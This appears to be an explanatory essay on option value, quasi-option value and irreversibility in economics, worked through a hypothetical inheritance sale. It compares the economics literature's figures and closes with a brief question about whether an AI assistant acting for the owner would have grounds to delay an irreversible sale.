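# Quasi-Option Value and Irreversibility: When Is It Right to Keep a Person's Options Open?

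## What does it mean to say that an open option has value?

Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open. The idea developed in the 1960s and 1970s from work on public decisions about nature, such as whether to close a park or log a redwood forest. Investment economists later developed a version for factories, mines and oil fields. In all of these cases, someone can take a step that is hard to reverse, doesn't yet know how things will turn out, and may know more after waiting. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can then make taking the step now look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of deciding with that later knowledge.

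Many decisions in private life have the same structure. Ruth has inherited her mother's house, and a buyer offers her £300,000 for it. She does not know whether she wants to live there. She thinks the two answers equally likely and expects to know within a year. If she does want to live there, keeping the house for good is worth £400,000 to her. If she doesn't, she will let it to tenants and put up with the bother, and keeping it for good is worth £160,000. The figures are invented, and both values for keeping the house are in today's money.

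### The economist's vocabulary

Ruth needs some way of setting a sure £300,000 against a house that may be worth a lot to her or not very much. The usual tool is expected value. In its guidelines for economic analysis the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2024), defines this as a sum: multiply each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. For keeping the house that gives

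½ × £400,000 + ½ × £160,000 = £280,000.

The £280,000 is the average value that a large number of people in Ruth's position would get. Ruth herself will never receive a house worth that amount.

Money that arrives later is also worth less than money today, and discounting measures how much less. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, sets the rate at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, with inflation already taken out. At that rate, £100 due in one year is worth £96.62 now, and £100 due in twenty years is worth about £50. Two of the 3.5 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. One point allows for catastrophes and other large risks that appraisals normally leave out, and the last half point reflects impatience. The rate is meant for public projects,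 and Ruth might reasonably pick another, but it will do here. If the price only keeps pace with inflation, selling for £300,000 in today's money a year from now is worth about £290,000 to her today. Leaving upkeep aside, a year's delay therefore costs her roughly £10,000.

Net present value combines expected value and discounting. It is the expected gain, in today's money, from acting now compared with never acting. Selling now brings £300,000 and never selling is worth £280,000, so the net present value of the sale is £20,000. Because that is positive, someone who looks only at net present value will tell Ruth to sell.

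Whether Ruth should mind the gamble itself depends on her attitude to risk. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, an article about offshore oil leases, the legal scholar Livermore compares a sure $10 with a 50% chance of $20. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them, since the expected values are equal, while a risk-averse person prefers the sure $10. If Ruth's only alternative were to keep the house for ever, she would give it up for any sure sum above £280,000 if she were risk-neutral, and might accept £250,000 if she were risk-averse. Livermore stresses that the option to delay has value even for a risk-neutral person. This matters because an argument for waiting that worked only for risk-averse people would be much weaker.

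EPA defines a person's willingness to pay for something as the largest amount they would hand over without ending up worse off. Consumer surplus is that amount minus the price. Suppose a walker would pay £30 for one visit to a park this year and £20 for a second. The second figure is lower because people will normally pay less for one more unit of a good than they paid for the last, as an appendix to the guidelines, EPA (2024), explains. If tickets cost £12, the walker's surplus is £18 on the first visit and £8 on the second, £26 in all. If there is only an even chance that the walker will ever want to go, the expected surplus is £13. Economists spent years on the separate question of whether £13 is also the most that such a walker would pay today to keep the park from closing.

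### Irreversible by degrees

A choice is irreversible if it removes later alternatives, or if the burden of undoing it would outweigh the benefit. In practice, most irreversible choices are of the second kind, because very few choices are strictly final.

Ruth's sale is a fair example. Suppose she sells, finds a year later that she wants to live in the house, and goes back to the buyer. If the buyer will sell it back for £320,000, she pays, and the mistake has cost her about £20,000 plus fees. She would still buy at £390,000, but not at £410,000, because living there is worth only £400,000 to her. If the buyer won't accept £400,000 or less, the sale is as final for her purposes as if the house had been knocked down. So whether the sale is a nuisance or a permanent loss depends on what the buyer will later accept.

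Irreversibility also comes in degrees in larger cases. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, takes the example of a forest cleared for farming. A similar-looking forest may eventually grow back, though its ecology will differ. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to reverse since, as Livermore points out, the gas can stay in the atmosphere and trap heat for hundreds of years. In business, the usual obstacle is that nobody wants to buy what the firm has built. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes most investment spending as largely irreversible because the firm cannot disinvest, which makes the money a sunk cost. The clearest case is equipment with a single use, such as the fishing fleets the OECD chapter mentions. Simple models treat a step as either reversible or irreversible, so a developer who clears the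 forest today can never get it back. That makes the mathematics easy to follow, but the results are weaker when a step is expensive to undo rather than impossible.

An irreversible step uses something up, and economists call the loss an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative that a person gives up. EPA gives the example of a drive to the store, which costs the driver's time as well as the petrol. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard text on the subject, argues that a firm that commits its money gives up the chance to wait for news, and should count the value of that chance among the costs of the project. The £20,000 that Ruth seems to gain by selling now is calculated without subtracting the value of her chance to wait.

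### Choice as a means, and choice for its own sake

People may like having choices for two different reasons. Ruth might want to keep the house available because she will know more next year and could then make a better decision. Or she might value having the choice itself, whatever she does with it.

Suppose instead that Ruth were already certain she would sell next year, whatever happened. Keeping the choice open for twelve more months could not improve her decision, and it would cost her £10,000. The open option would be worthless as a means, so if she still wanted it, she would be valuing choice for its own sake.

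In standard economics, choice has value only as a means. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, illustrates this with the budget set, which is everything a shopper can afford to buy. In the standard theory, the set is worth exactly as much as the best thing in it, so a shopper left with only the basket they would have picked anyway is no worse off. Sen thought economists had too quickly dropped the view that choice also has value in itself. In his best-known case against them, two people go without food, one because there is none and the other because of a religious fast. Their bodies are in the same state, but Sen holds that the person who is fasting is better off, because that person could have eaten.

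Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that this kind of view cannot be made consistent. The argument compares menus, that is, sets of alternatives from which a person gets to choose, and it starts from five conditions which anyone who values choice for itself ought to accept:

- If reasonable people can differ over which of two options is better, a menu with both offers more valuable freedom of choice than a menu with one.
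- Adding an option adds nothing if every rational person must rank it below something already on the menu.
- Adding an option never makes the freedom of choice on offer less valuable.
- All menus with a single option are level, since none of them offers any choice.
- The ranking is transitive: if one menu is at least as good as another, and that one at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

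Gustafsson's insurance example shows the clash. Reasonable people differ over whether to buy a policy or skip it, but anyone would rather have the policy free than do either. Adding "buy" and "skip" to a menu with only the free policy therefore adds no valuable freedom of choice, so the free policy alone is as good in this respect as all three options together. All three are at least as good as "buy" and "skip", which together are better than "buy" alone. It follows that being forced to take a free policy offers more valuable freedom of choice than being forced to buy one, which is absurd, because neither offers any freedom of choice. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake.

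A defender of Sen's view could still give up one of the five conditions. The most likely one is the claim that clearly worse options add nothing, since a person may care that nobody forced the free policy on them even if they would never have turned it down. But the economists' case for keeping options open does not depend on this dispute. It treats an open option purely as a means, and Gustafsson accepts that choice is often valuable in that way, calling the point "fairly uncontroversial". The economists' argument therefore gives Ruth a reason to wait only if she might learn something that could change what she does.

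### Three quantities with one name

"Option value" has meant at least three things, and confusing them has had consequences outside economics. In 1989 a US federal appeals court, ruling on how to assess damage to natural resources, grouped option value with the value people place on the mere existence of a place they will never use. Livermore calls this a mistake and lists a book he co-authored among the works that confused the concepts.

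The oldest of the three goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), which pointed to people who expect to visit a park one day but never do, and who might still pay something to keep it there. Ten years later, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, identified the expected gain from being able to use later information if one puts off an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher called this gain quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) treated a firm's opportunity to invest as a right without an obligation, much like an option on a share, and worked out real option value, which is what the firm gains from being free to choose when to invest.

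Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, draws the main distinction between the kinds of option value. Option value in Weisbrod's tradition depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value and real option value involve learning over time, do not depend on risk aversion, and are never negative. Fisher also argues that quasi-option value and real option value are formally the same, whereas Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that they are related but distinct.

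### From the dam to the assistant

Ruth's position does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Livermore observes that Weisbrod's concept deals with people who are unsure of their own preferences, while real options deal with decision-makers who are unsure of costs and benefits. A ministry considering a dam, for example, knows roughly what it wants and is waiting for information about the river. Ruth is unsure what she will want, as Weisbrod's park visitors are, but she also expects to find out, so she is waiting for information about herself. That information may not arrive on schedule the way a hydrological survey does, and she may have to live in the house to get it.

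Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that reads her mail, advises her and can accept an offer in her name. She has told it to sort out the house, and the £300,000 offer lapses on Friday. The assistant can accept, refuse, or ask the buyer for more time. In the dam case, one ministry makes the decision, learns from waiting and answers for the result. Here the assistant may make the decision, while Ruth does most of the learning and lives with the result. The assistant may also be wrong about how unsure she is. Does reasoning that economists developed for dams and factories give the assistant grounds to keep a user's options open when she is unsure of her own values, even if doing so costs her £10,000 a year?

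## Why can waiting be better than the choice with the highest expected value?

The calculation that favoured selling compares only two plans, selling the house now and keeping it for good. Ruth could also keep the house for a year, find out whether she wants to live there, and then either move in or sell. If that plan has an expected value above £300,000, selling now is the better of the first two plans but not the best of the three. Ruth can still rely on expected values if she also calculates one for waiting.

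### Two periods and no way back

Arrow and Fisher made the argument about wild land, and Fisher later gave a very simple version of it. A decision-maker controls a tract of land for two periods and can preserve or develop it in each. If she develops it in the first period, it stays developed, so only preserving it leaves her a choice in the second. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, use the geysers of Yellowstone to show how lopsided such a choice can be. If the country keeps the park and later needs the energy badly, it can repeal the law protecting it and build power plants there. If it builds the plants first, they draw off the hot water, the pressure underground falls, and Old Faithful eventually stops and can't be restarted by any later law.

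The decision-maker doesn't know what the land will be worth later. A preserved forest may contain a plant that cures some disease, or it may not. Before the second period begins she finds out, and she finds out whether or not she has developed the land in the meantime. This is independent learning. Fisher and Krutilla think it fits endangered species, because biologists discover what a plant is good for by studying it, and clearing its habitat tells them nothing. (Where people can learn only by taking the step, the argument changes a good deal.)

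Let P₁ and P₂ stand for the benefits of preserved land in the two periods, D₁ and D₂ for the benefits of developed land, and E[…] for an expected value. If she develops now, she gets

D₁ + E[D₂].

If she preserves now, she can look before she chooses again, and then take whichever use has turned out better. That is worth

P₁ + E[max(P₂, D₂)],

where "max" picks the larger of the two numbers. If no information is coming, or if it is coming and she ignores it, she will know no more later than she knows today. The best she can do is pick the use with the better average, and preserving now is worth only

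P₁ + max(E[P₂], E[D₂]).

The difference between these two values of preserving is the quasi-option value:

QOV = E[max(P₂, D₂)] − max(E[P₂], E[D₂]).

In words, it is the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes.

The quasi-option value can never be negative. However things turn out, the larger of P₂ and D₂ is at least as large as P₂, so its average is at least E[P₂]. By the same reasoning, its average is at least E[D₂], so it is at least the larger of E[P₂] and E[D₂]. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. A convex function is roughly one whose graph never bends downwards. The quasi-option value is zero when the same use turns out best whatever she learns, because the news then can't change what she does.

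The proof does not depend on a dislike of risk. The inequality holds whether benefits are measured in money, as a risk-neutral person counts them, or in a risk-averse person's utilities, which give each extra pound less weight than the last.

Someone who has already developed the land can't act on later news, so the prospect of news doesn't change the value of developing now. It can only raise the value of preserving. In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler (2002) sets out the model as a decision tree and concludes that the prospect of learning can turn a decision to develop into a decision to preserve, but not the reverse.

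This argument assumes that she develops the whole tract or none of it. Fisher and Krutilla derive this from the assumption that benefits rise or fall in proportion to the area developed, and they note that the result may not hold if she can develop any fraction of it. A house sale is all or nothing, so Ruth can ignore that complication.

### Ruth's year

The sums are easier on a scale of points. Letting the house, Ruth's worst outcome at £160,000, scores 0, and living in it, worth £400,000 to her, scores 100, so each point is worth £2,400. Selling now scores about 58 and selling in a year about 54. Rounding these to 60 and 55 changes the results by only a few thousand pounds. Keeping the house for good scores 50, the average of 100 and 0.

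If Ruth waits and learns, there is an even chance that she will want to live in the house, which gives her 100. Otherwise she sells it for 55. Waiting is therefore worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 55 = 77.5.

If she waits and learns nothing, she sells, because a sale is then worth 55 points and the house is worth 50 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 77.5 − 55 = 22.5 points, or about £54,000. Waiting is better than selling now by only 17.5 points, or about £42,000, because the delay lowers the value of a sale by 5 points.

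In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) interprets such a figure as the expected loss from taking a step that one later wishes one could undo. If Ruth sells and then finds that she wants to live in the house, she has given up a home worth 100 to her for a sale worth 55, a loss of 45. There is an even chance of this happening, so her expected loss is again 22.5. This shortcut works whenever the person would take the irreversible step if no news were coming.

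Waiting is also a gamble, though a mild one, because it leaves Ruth with either 100 or 55 instead of a sure 60 today. A very cautious person might still take the 60, but she would be refusing an even chance of gaining 40 points to avoid an even chance of losing 5.

These sums rest on a doubtful assumption, that Ruth will know what she wants in a year. Suppose the chance of that is p, and that otherwise she will be as unsure as she is now. Waiting is then worth 55 + 22.5p, which exceeds 60 when p is above 5 ÷ 22.5, or about 22%. (Without the rounding it is about 18%.) So Ruth should wait even if she thinks she will probably learn nothing in that year. The threshold is low because she loses only 5 points by waiting a year. If she lost 10, she would need a 40% chance of learning what she wants.

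She might also end the year with a hunch. If it is right no more than 55% of the time, it is worth nothing to her, because selling for 55 is at least as good as living in the house even when her hunch is that she should live there. A more accurate hunch has some value, and if it is right more than 65% of the time, waiting is better than selling now.

### The forest and the ring road

Henry (1974) reached the same result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of planners deciding whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. If they preserved the forests, they could still clear them the next year, but they could not undo the clearing. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect".

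Even a risk-neutral person, who cares only about averages, can go wrong by taking the average too early. Suppose the forest will prove either very valuable to Parisians or worthless. A planner who uses the average treats it as a forest of middling value, and there is no point in keeping options open on a forest whose value is already settled. But if the planners wait until they learn its value, they can keep the forest if it is valuable and build the road if it is worthless. The bad outcome therefore does them less harm than the average implies. Similarly, the average of 50 for Ruth's house includes a 0 that she would never have to accept, since she could sell for 55 instead.

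This is also why waiting for news can be worthwhile even if the news may be bad. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) gives the example of tropical rainforests, where the mere prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more forest now, even though the research may find that the forests are worth less than people believe.

Experienced analysts used averages in 1974 and continued to do so later. Fisher grants that the practice may look irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have followed it. It does not always do harm. Mäler points out that if a decision-maker can reverse the step later at no cost, the analysis can leave out the prospect of new information. Suppose Ruth's buyer promises to sell the house back next year at the price she would then have got for it, 55 points in today's money. If she sells now and later wants to live there,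 she ends up with 60 − 55 + 100 = 105. If she doesn't, she keeps her 60. Selling now is then worth 82.5 on average, against 77.5 for waiting, and the difference of 5 comes entirely from the delay. What she learns next year helps her equally either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the simple sum that favored selling gives the right answer.

### Freeman's objection

Ten years after the original papers, *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (Freeman, 1984) disputed the claim that quasi-option value must be positive. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) replied that Freeman had worked out a different quantity and given it the same name.

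In Freeman's example, developing a piece of land brings a known immediate gain, G. Later the development either does good or does harm of size H, and on average it does more good than harm. Someone who waits to learn which it will be can avoid the harm. If the probability of harm is h, waiting avoids an average loss of h × H, which is the quasi-option value. But waiting also means giving up G, so the net benefit of preserving the land is h × H − G, which is negative whenever G is greater than h × H. According to Fisher and Hanemann, Freeman mistook this net benefit for the quasi-option value.

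Suppose a developer offers Ruth 80 points, about £352,000, for this week only, and next year's price stays at 55. Waiting is still worth 77.5, so she should sell. The net benefit of waiting has fallen from 17.5 to -2.5. The quasi-option value is still 22.5, because she would gain just as much from learning if she kept the house, but the developer's offer is high enough to outweigh it.

The dispute is partly about words, since either side would tell Ruth to take the 80. But Fisher and Hanemann's usage is more helpful because it separates what waiting gains from what it gives up. It also lets them show that someone who ignores the chance of learning either understates the advantage of preserving over developing or gets it right, which is hard to see with Freeman's quantity. Freeman's paper also discussed land where only development produces the information, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted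 that their conclusion doesn't apply there.

### When Ruth should sell anyway

In Arrow and Fisher's account, irreversibility lowers the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", so an irreversible project can still be worth doing. Fisher and Hanemann quote this account against Freeman.

That can also happen to Ruth without an unusually generous buyer, if she is already fairly sure what she wants. In the table, the price is back at 60 and Ruth is certain to know in a year whether she wants to live in the house. Only the probability that she will want to live there changes.

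| Chance that she will want to live there | Selling now | Waiting, then choosing | Quasi-option value | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 57.25 | 2.25 | Sell |
| 10% | 60 | 59.5 | 4.5 | Sell |
| 50% | 60 | 77.5 | 22.5 | Wait |
| 55% | 60 | 79.75 | 24.75 | Wait |
| 90% | 60 | 95.5 | 5.5 | Wait |

She should sell at once if the chance is below about 11%. The quasi-option value is highest at 55%, where keeping the house and selling it next year are equally good on average, and it shrinks as she becomes surer in either direction. At 90% she should certainly not sell, but the prospect of learning more is only a small part of the reason, because she would keep the house even if she expected no news. Quasi-option value therefore matters little for people who are nearly sure what they want, even when the step is permanent.

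The 22.5 is also more than Ruth should pay to find out her answer. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision. Quasi-option value is usually described as a conditional value of information, because it measures what the news is worth to someone who has already decided not to take the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show that it is always at least as large as the value of the news to someone who hasn't decided yet. With the price at 60, Ruth would sell now and get 60 if she expected to learn nothing, but would wait and get 77.5 if she expected to learn. So if she could learn only by paying an adviser, she should pay at most 17.5. With the offer of 80, she should pay nothing, because she would sell whatever the adviser told her, even though her quasi-option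 value is still 22.5.

Published figures for quasi-option value are hard to compare because writers use different baselines. The OECD chapter measures it against the better of selling now and keeping for good, which in Ruth's case gives 17.5. Mäler measures it against keeping for good, which gives 27.5, but 5 of those points come from being able to sell next year, even if she learns nothing. The inequality above gives 22.5, the only one of the three figures that isolates what learning adds once she has decided to wait.

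### A correction to a bad sum

Fisher and Krutilla describe quasi-option value as the subsidy to preservation that would lead a careless decision-maker to the right choice. Its inventors did not mean it as one more benefit of keeping things as they are. If Ruth ignores what she could learn by waiting, she compares 60 for selling now with 55 for selling next year, and sells now. If someone adds 22.5 to the 55, she compares 60 with 77.5, and waits. Subtracting 22.5 from the value of selling now, as a tax, leads to the same choice. In 1985 Graham-Tomasi proposed calling that correction a "quasi-option tax" so that nobody would confuse it with the value of information.

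If Ruth has calculated the value of waiting correctly, her figure of 77.5 already includes the benefit of keeping her options open. If she adds another 22.5 for that benefit, she values waiting at 100, as if she were certain to want to live in the house. She would then turn down the developer's 80, even though it is worth more than waiting. Her assistant could make the same mistake. If it has already worked out what she can expect from deciding next year, it should not add a bonus because the choice stays open.

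Freeman had written that quasi-option value is a result of a well-built analysis and can't be an input to one, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted this. Freeman and colleagues wrote in a later textbook, quoted in the OECD chapter, that "the calculation would be redundant" for anyone who already knows how to plan around future information. Quasi-option value is therefore mainly useful as a warning about how analysts usually work and as a measure of how large their errors may be.

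### A wild corn in Jalisco

The size of that error depends on the case, and few people have tried to measure it. Fisher and Hanemann tried in a 1989 paper, using a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, but this plant is a perennial. If breeders could cross the two, corn would become cheaper to grow. Developing the area would have eliminated that chance.

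The authors used simplified supply and demand curves for American corn to estimate how much buyers and growers together would gain from a cheaper variety. In the best case, the gain was $6.82 billion a year. They assumed a one-in-four chance of any gain, which brought the expected benefit of preserving the area down to $0.763 billion. They assumed an expected benefit of $3.111 billion for developing it, about four times as much, so expected future benefits alone favor development.

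The quasi-option value nevertheless came to $0.328 billion. It comes from the cases in which the new corn turns out to be worth more than the development, so a planner who had waited would keep the land wild. The paper concludes that nobody should develop the area now unless the immediate benefits exceed those of preserving it by more than that sum. A planner who ignored learning would develop it for any immediate advantage.

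The figure illustrates the method but is poor evidence of that mountainside's real value. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical and admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant. They also assumed the probabilities and simply set the benefits of development at the same order of magnitude as those of preservation. As an alternative, they suggest asking planners directly how much they would pay for information about the future benefits, given that they don't develop now. Fisher and Hanemann concede that this question is complicated and suits a sophisticated official rather than a member of the public.

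The OECD chapter describes an estimate for forests in Costa Rica that Bulte and colleagues published in 2002. They found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries and how fast that value will rise as forests become scarcer. Ruth's choice also depends on an ordinary question, whether living in the house would really be worth 100 points to her. If the true figure is 70, her quasi-option value falls from 22.5 to 7.5, and waiting beats selling now by only 2.5 points, or £6,000.

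## How good must a choice be before it is right to commit?

Waiting is worth 77.5 points to Ruth, which is equivalent to a price of £346,000, so she should sell today only for more than that. If her only alternative were to keep the house for good, she should accept anything above £280,000. Being able to decide next year therefore raises her minimum price today by £66,000, as long as next year's price stays at 55 points.

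Economists ask how far the benefits of a factory, mine or oil field must exceed its cost before a firm should commit its money. In one standard model, with ordinary-looking numbers, the project must be worth at least twice its cost.

### A factory as an option

An investment opportunity resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it for less than it is worth. If it falls below, the holder can let the option expire and lose only what the option cost. For a firm that could build a factory, the factory corresponds to the share and the building cost to the fixed price. Firms get such opportunities from patents, land, know-how or reputation, and Pindyck thinks these opportunities account for a substantial part of most firms' market value. Building the factory uses up, or "kills", the opportunity.

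Dixit and Pindyck explain this with a widget factory. It costs $1,600, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and will stay there from then on. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it gets $200 at once and then $200 a year on average. At 10%, that later income is worth $2,000 today, so the net present value is

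−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600.

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen. The factory will then be worth $3,300, which leaves a profit of $1,700. There is an even chance of this, a year from now, so waiting is worth

½ × 1,700 ÷ 1.1 = $773.

Waiting is therefore worth $173 more than building now, and this difference is the real option value. Pindyck reaches the same decision by adding up the full cost of building now. The firm pays $1,600 in cash and gives up an option worth $773, a total of $2,373, for a factory worth $2,200.

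Pindyck works through a version of the example with every sum halved. On the scale used here, the firm should build now if the factory costs less than about $1,283, because the income it would lose by waiting then outweighs the chance to avoid a mistake. The factory must therefore be worth at least about 1.7 times its cost to justify building now. At the original cost of $1,600, the firm should build now only if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

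Pindyck shows that insuring against a fall in the price doesn't make building now the better choice. The firm can make its income certain by selling widgets in advance at the expected price, but a factory built today still brings a gain of $600, while waiting is worth $773. Insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one without recovering the $1,600 the firm would have saved by not building.

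### Twice the cost

The widget firm gets all its news on a single day. McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied a harder case, in which a project's value keeps changing and nobody ever learns where it will end up. The firm can wait as long as it likes before paying a fixed cost for the project, and it must decide how high the value should be before it pays.

Call the project's value V and its cost I. In Pindyck's presentation of the model, three other numbers matter. The volatility σ measures how much V typically moves in a year, r is the riskless interest rate, and δ is the yearly return the firm misses because it doesn't yet own the project. For an apartment building, δ would be the net rent as a share of the building's value. While the firm waits, its option is worth aVᵇ, where a is a constant and b is the larger solution of

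½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

At the threshold V*, the option must be worth exactly what the firm would gain by using it, so aVᵇ = V − I. The two sides must also rise at the same rate there, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. Solving the two conditions together gives

V* = I × b ÷ (b − 1).

With r and δ at 4% and a volatility of 20%, the equation for b reduces to b(b − 1) = 2, so b is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At that point the option is worth as much as the cash cost, and the two together equal the value of the project.

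The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. The table applies the formula with r at 4% and shows the minimum ratio of a project's value to its cost needed to justify committing.

| Volatility | Missed return of 4% a year | Missed return of 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 1.78 |

Pindyck calls volatilities of 20% and 30% conservative for many projects. Higher volatility makes the opportunity to invest more valuable but makes the firm slower to invest. Pindyck suggests this helps explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices fell in that period but became harder to predict. A firm that loses nothing by waiting should never invest, however valuable the project becomes.

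Ruth shouldn't take "twice the cost" as a rule of thumb, because the model assumes an endless stream of news and she expects one piece within about a year. The version of the model that uses market prices also requires a traded asset whose price moves exactly with the project's value. That is reasonable for a copper mine, but no traded asset tracks how much living in her mother's house is worth to Ruth. Without such an asset, one can still solve the problem by choosing a discount rate, but Pindyck concedes that there is no theory for choosing the correct rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

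### Only bad news gives a reason to wait

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Ben Bernanke (1980) showed that a firm should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

Delaying the widget factory by a year loses $200 of income but saves about $145, because the firm pays the $1,600 a year later. The delay costs about $55 overall. If the firm builds now and the price falls, it will have paid $1,600 for a factory worth $1,100, a loss of $500. Half of that, discounted for a year, is $227. This is more than the cost of the delay, so the firm should wait. The difference is the same $173 as before, apart from rounding.

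This calculation does not use the good price of $300. If that price were $500, the net present value of building now would rise from $600 to $1,600 and the value of waiting from $773 to $1,773, so waiting would still be better by $173. If instead the bad price were $50 rather than $100, the net present value of building now would fall to $350 while waiting would still be worth $773, and the gap would grow to $423. The advantage of waiting depends on the bad price but not the good one, which economists call the bad news principle. Bernanke concludes that a firm may be right to start a project with a small net present value today and put off another with a very large one.

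When Ruth thinks about selling, the bad news would be learning later that she wants to live in the house. As before, her expected loss from selling by mistake is 22.5 points, compared with the 5 she would lose by waiting. Whether renting out the house would be worth 0 points or 20 doesn't affect her decision, because if she didn't want to live there she would sell it for 55. She needs to ask how likely she is to regret the sale, and how much, but not how glad she might be to have sold.

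The principle depends on the cost of delay being fixed. In Bernanke's model, that cost is a known rise in the cost of building. If a boom brought in competitors who took the firm's customers while it waited, delay would cost more in good times than in bad, and the firm would have to consider good news as well as bad.

### Fisher's equation

The widget example gives two figures for the value of waiting, $173 and $227, and the second is the quasi-option value. If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, it would build anyway, because the factory would still be worth $2,200 on average. That plan is worth 600 ÷ 1.1, or $545, and subtracting it from $773 leaves $227. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) uses these figures to show that real option value and quasi-option value differ even in Dixit and Pindyck's own example.

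Fisher's claim that they are the same had a practical aim: it would let environmental economists borrow results from the much larger literature on business investment. Fisher wrote the real option value as the difference between two best choices,

max{build now, wait and learn} − max{build now, wait without learning},

and then cancelled what the two had in common. That left the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which is the quasi-option value.

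With the widget numbers, the expression is max{600, 773} − max{600, 545} = 773 − 600 = 173. Fisher's cancellation would give 773 − 545, or 227, but it works only if a firm that expected no news would also wait. The widget firm would build now in that case, because 600 exceeds 545.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, identified the flaws in Fisher's proof and split the real option value into the quasi-option value and what they called the pure postponement value. The pure postponement value is what the firm gains or loses by delaying when no news is coming. For the widget factory, it is $545 − $600, or about −$55, which is the cost of delay in Bernanke's rule. Fisher conceded the point in a published reply in 2005.

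However, Fisher was right about a special case. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, showed that the two values can coincide when the decision-maker would wait even without expecting new information. If the widget factory cost $2,200, for example, its net present value would be zero and both option values would be $500. The two values differ when a project looks worth doing today, which is also when someone might be tempted to commit too early.

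### When to act now

Traeger gave the exact relation between the two in *What's the Option?* (2013), using a third quantity, the simple option value. This is the gain from being able to act later rather than never, with no new information. Ruth's figures are:

- Net present value of selling: 60 − 50 = 10.
- Simple option value: 55 − 50 = 5, because a sale next year is better than keeping the house for good.
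- Quasi-option value: 22.5, as before.

Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value is greater than the quasi-option value plus the simple option value. The net present value is how much better it is to act now than never to act, and the sum is how much better it is to wait and then choose than never to act. For Ruth, selling now is 10 points better than never selling, while waiting and then choosing is 27.5 points better, so she should wait. The difference, 17.5 points, is her real option value.

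The simple option value is easy to forget, and leaving it out can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose there is only a 15% chance that Ruth will want to live in the house. Keeping it for good is then worth 15 points and selling it now is worth 60, so the net present value of selling is 45. The quasi-option value is only 6.75, and someone who compared just those two numbers would tell her to sell at once. But she could still sell next year for 55, which gives a simple option value of 40, so waiting would postpone most of the 45-point gain, not lose it. The two option values add up to 46.75, which is more than 45. She should therefore wait, though waiting is only slightly better, at 61.75 points against 60 for selling now.

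The full formula is

real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − max(net present value, 0) − min(W − A, 0),

where W is the value of waiting with learning and A is the value of acting now. The last term matters only when acting now is better. If the developer offers Ruth 80, the net present value of selling is 30 and waiting is worse than selling by 2.5. The formula gives 27.5 − 30 + 2.5 = 0. The right to wait is worth nothing extra to her then, because she wouldn't use it, but it can't have a negative value, since nobody forces her to wait.

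In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and will bring in either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. The decision-maker can go ahead now or wait one period and find out which it will be. Let β be the discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives next period. Without news, the delayed project would be worth β, which is the simple option value. With news, the decision-maker would go ahead only in the good case, gaining 3 with a probability of one half, so waiting is worth 1.5β. The quasi-option value is the remaining 0.5β. Waiting is right if 1.5β is greater than 1, so the decision-maker must be patient enough for β to exceed two thirds.

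If a period is one year, a discount factor of two thirds means a discount rate of 50%, and hardly anyone is that impatient. But a lower rate gives the same factor over a longer period. At the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year, the decision-maker should wait if the news is eleven years away and act now if it is twelve years away.

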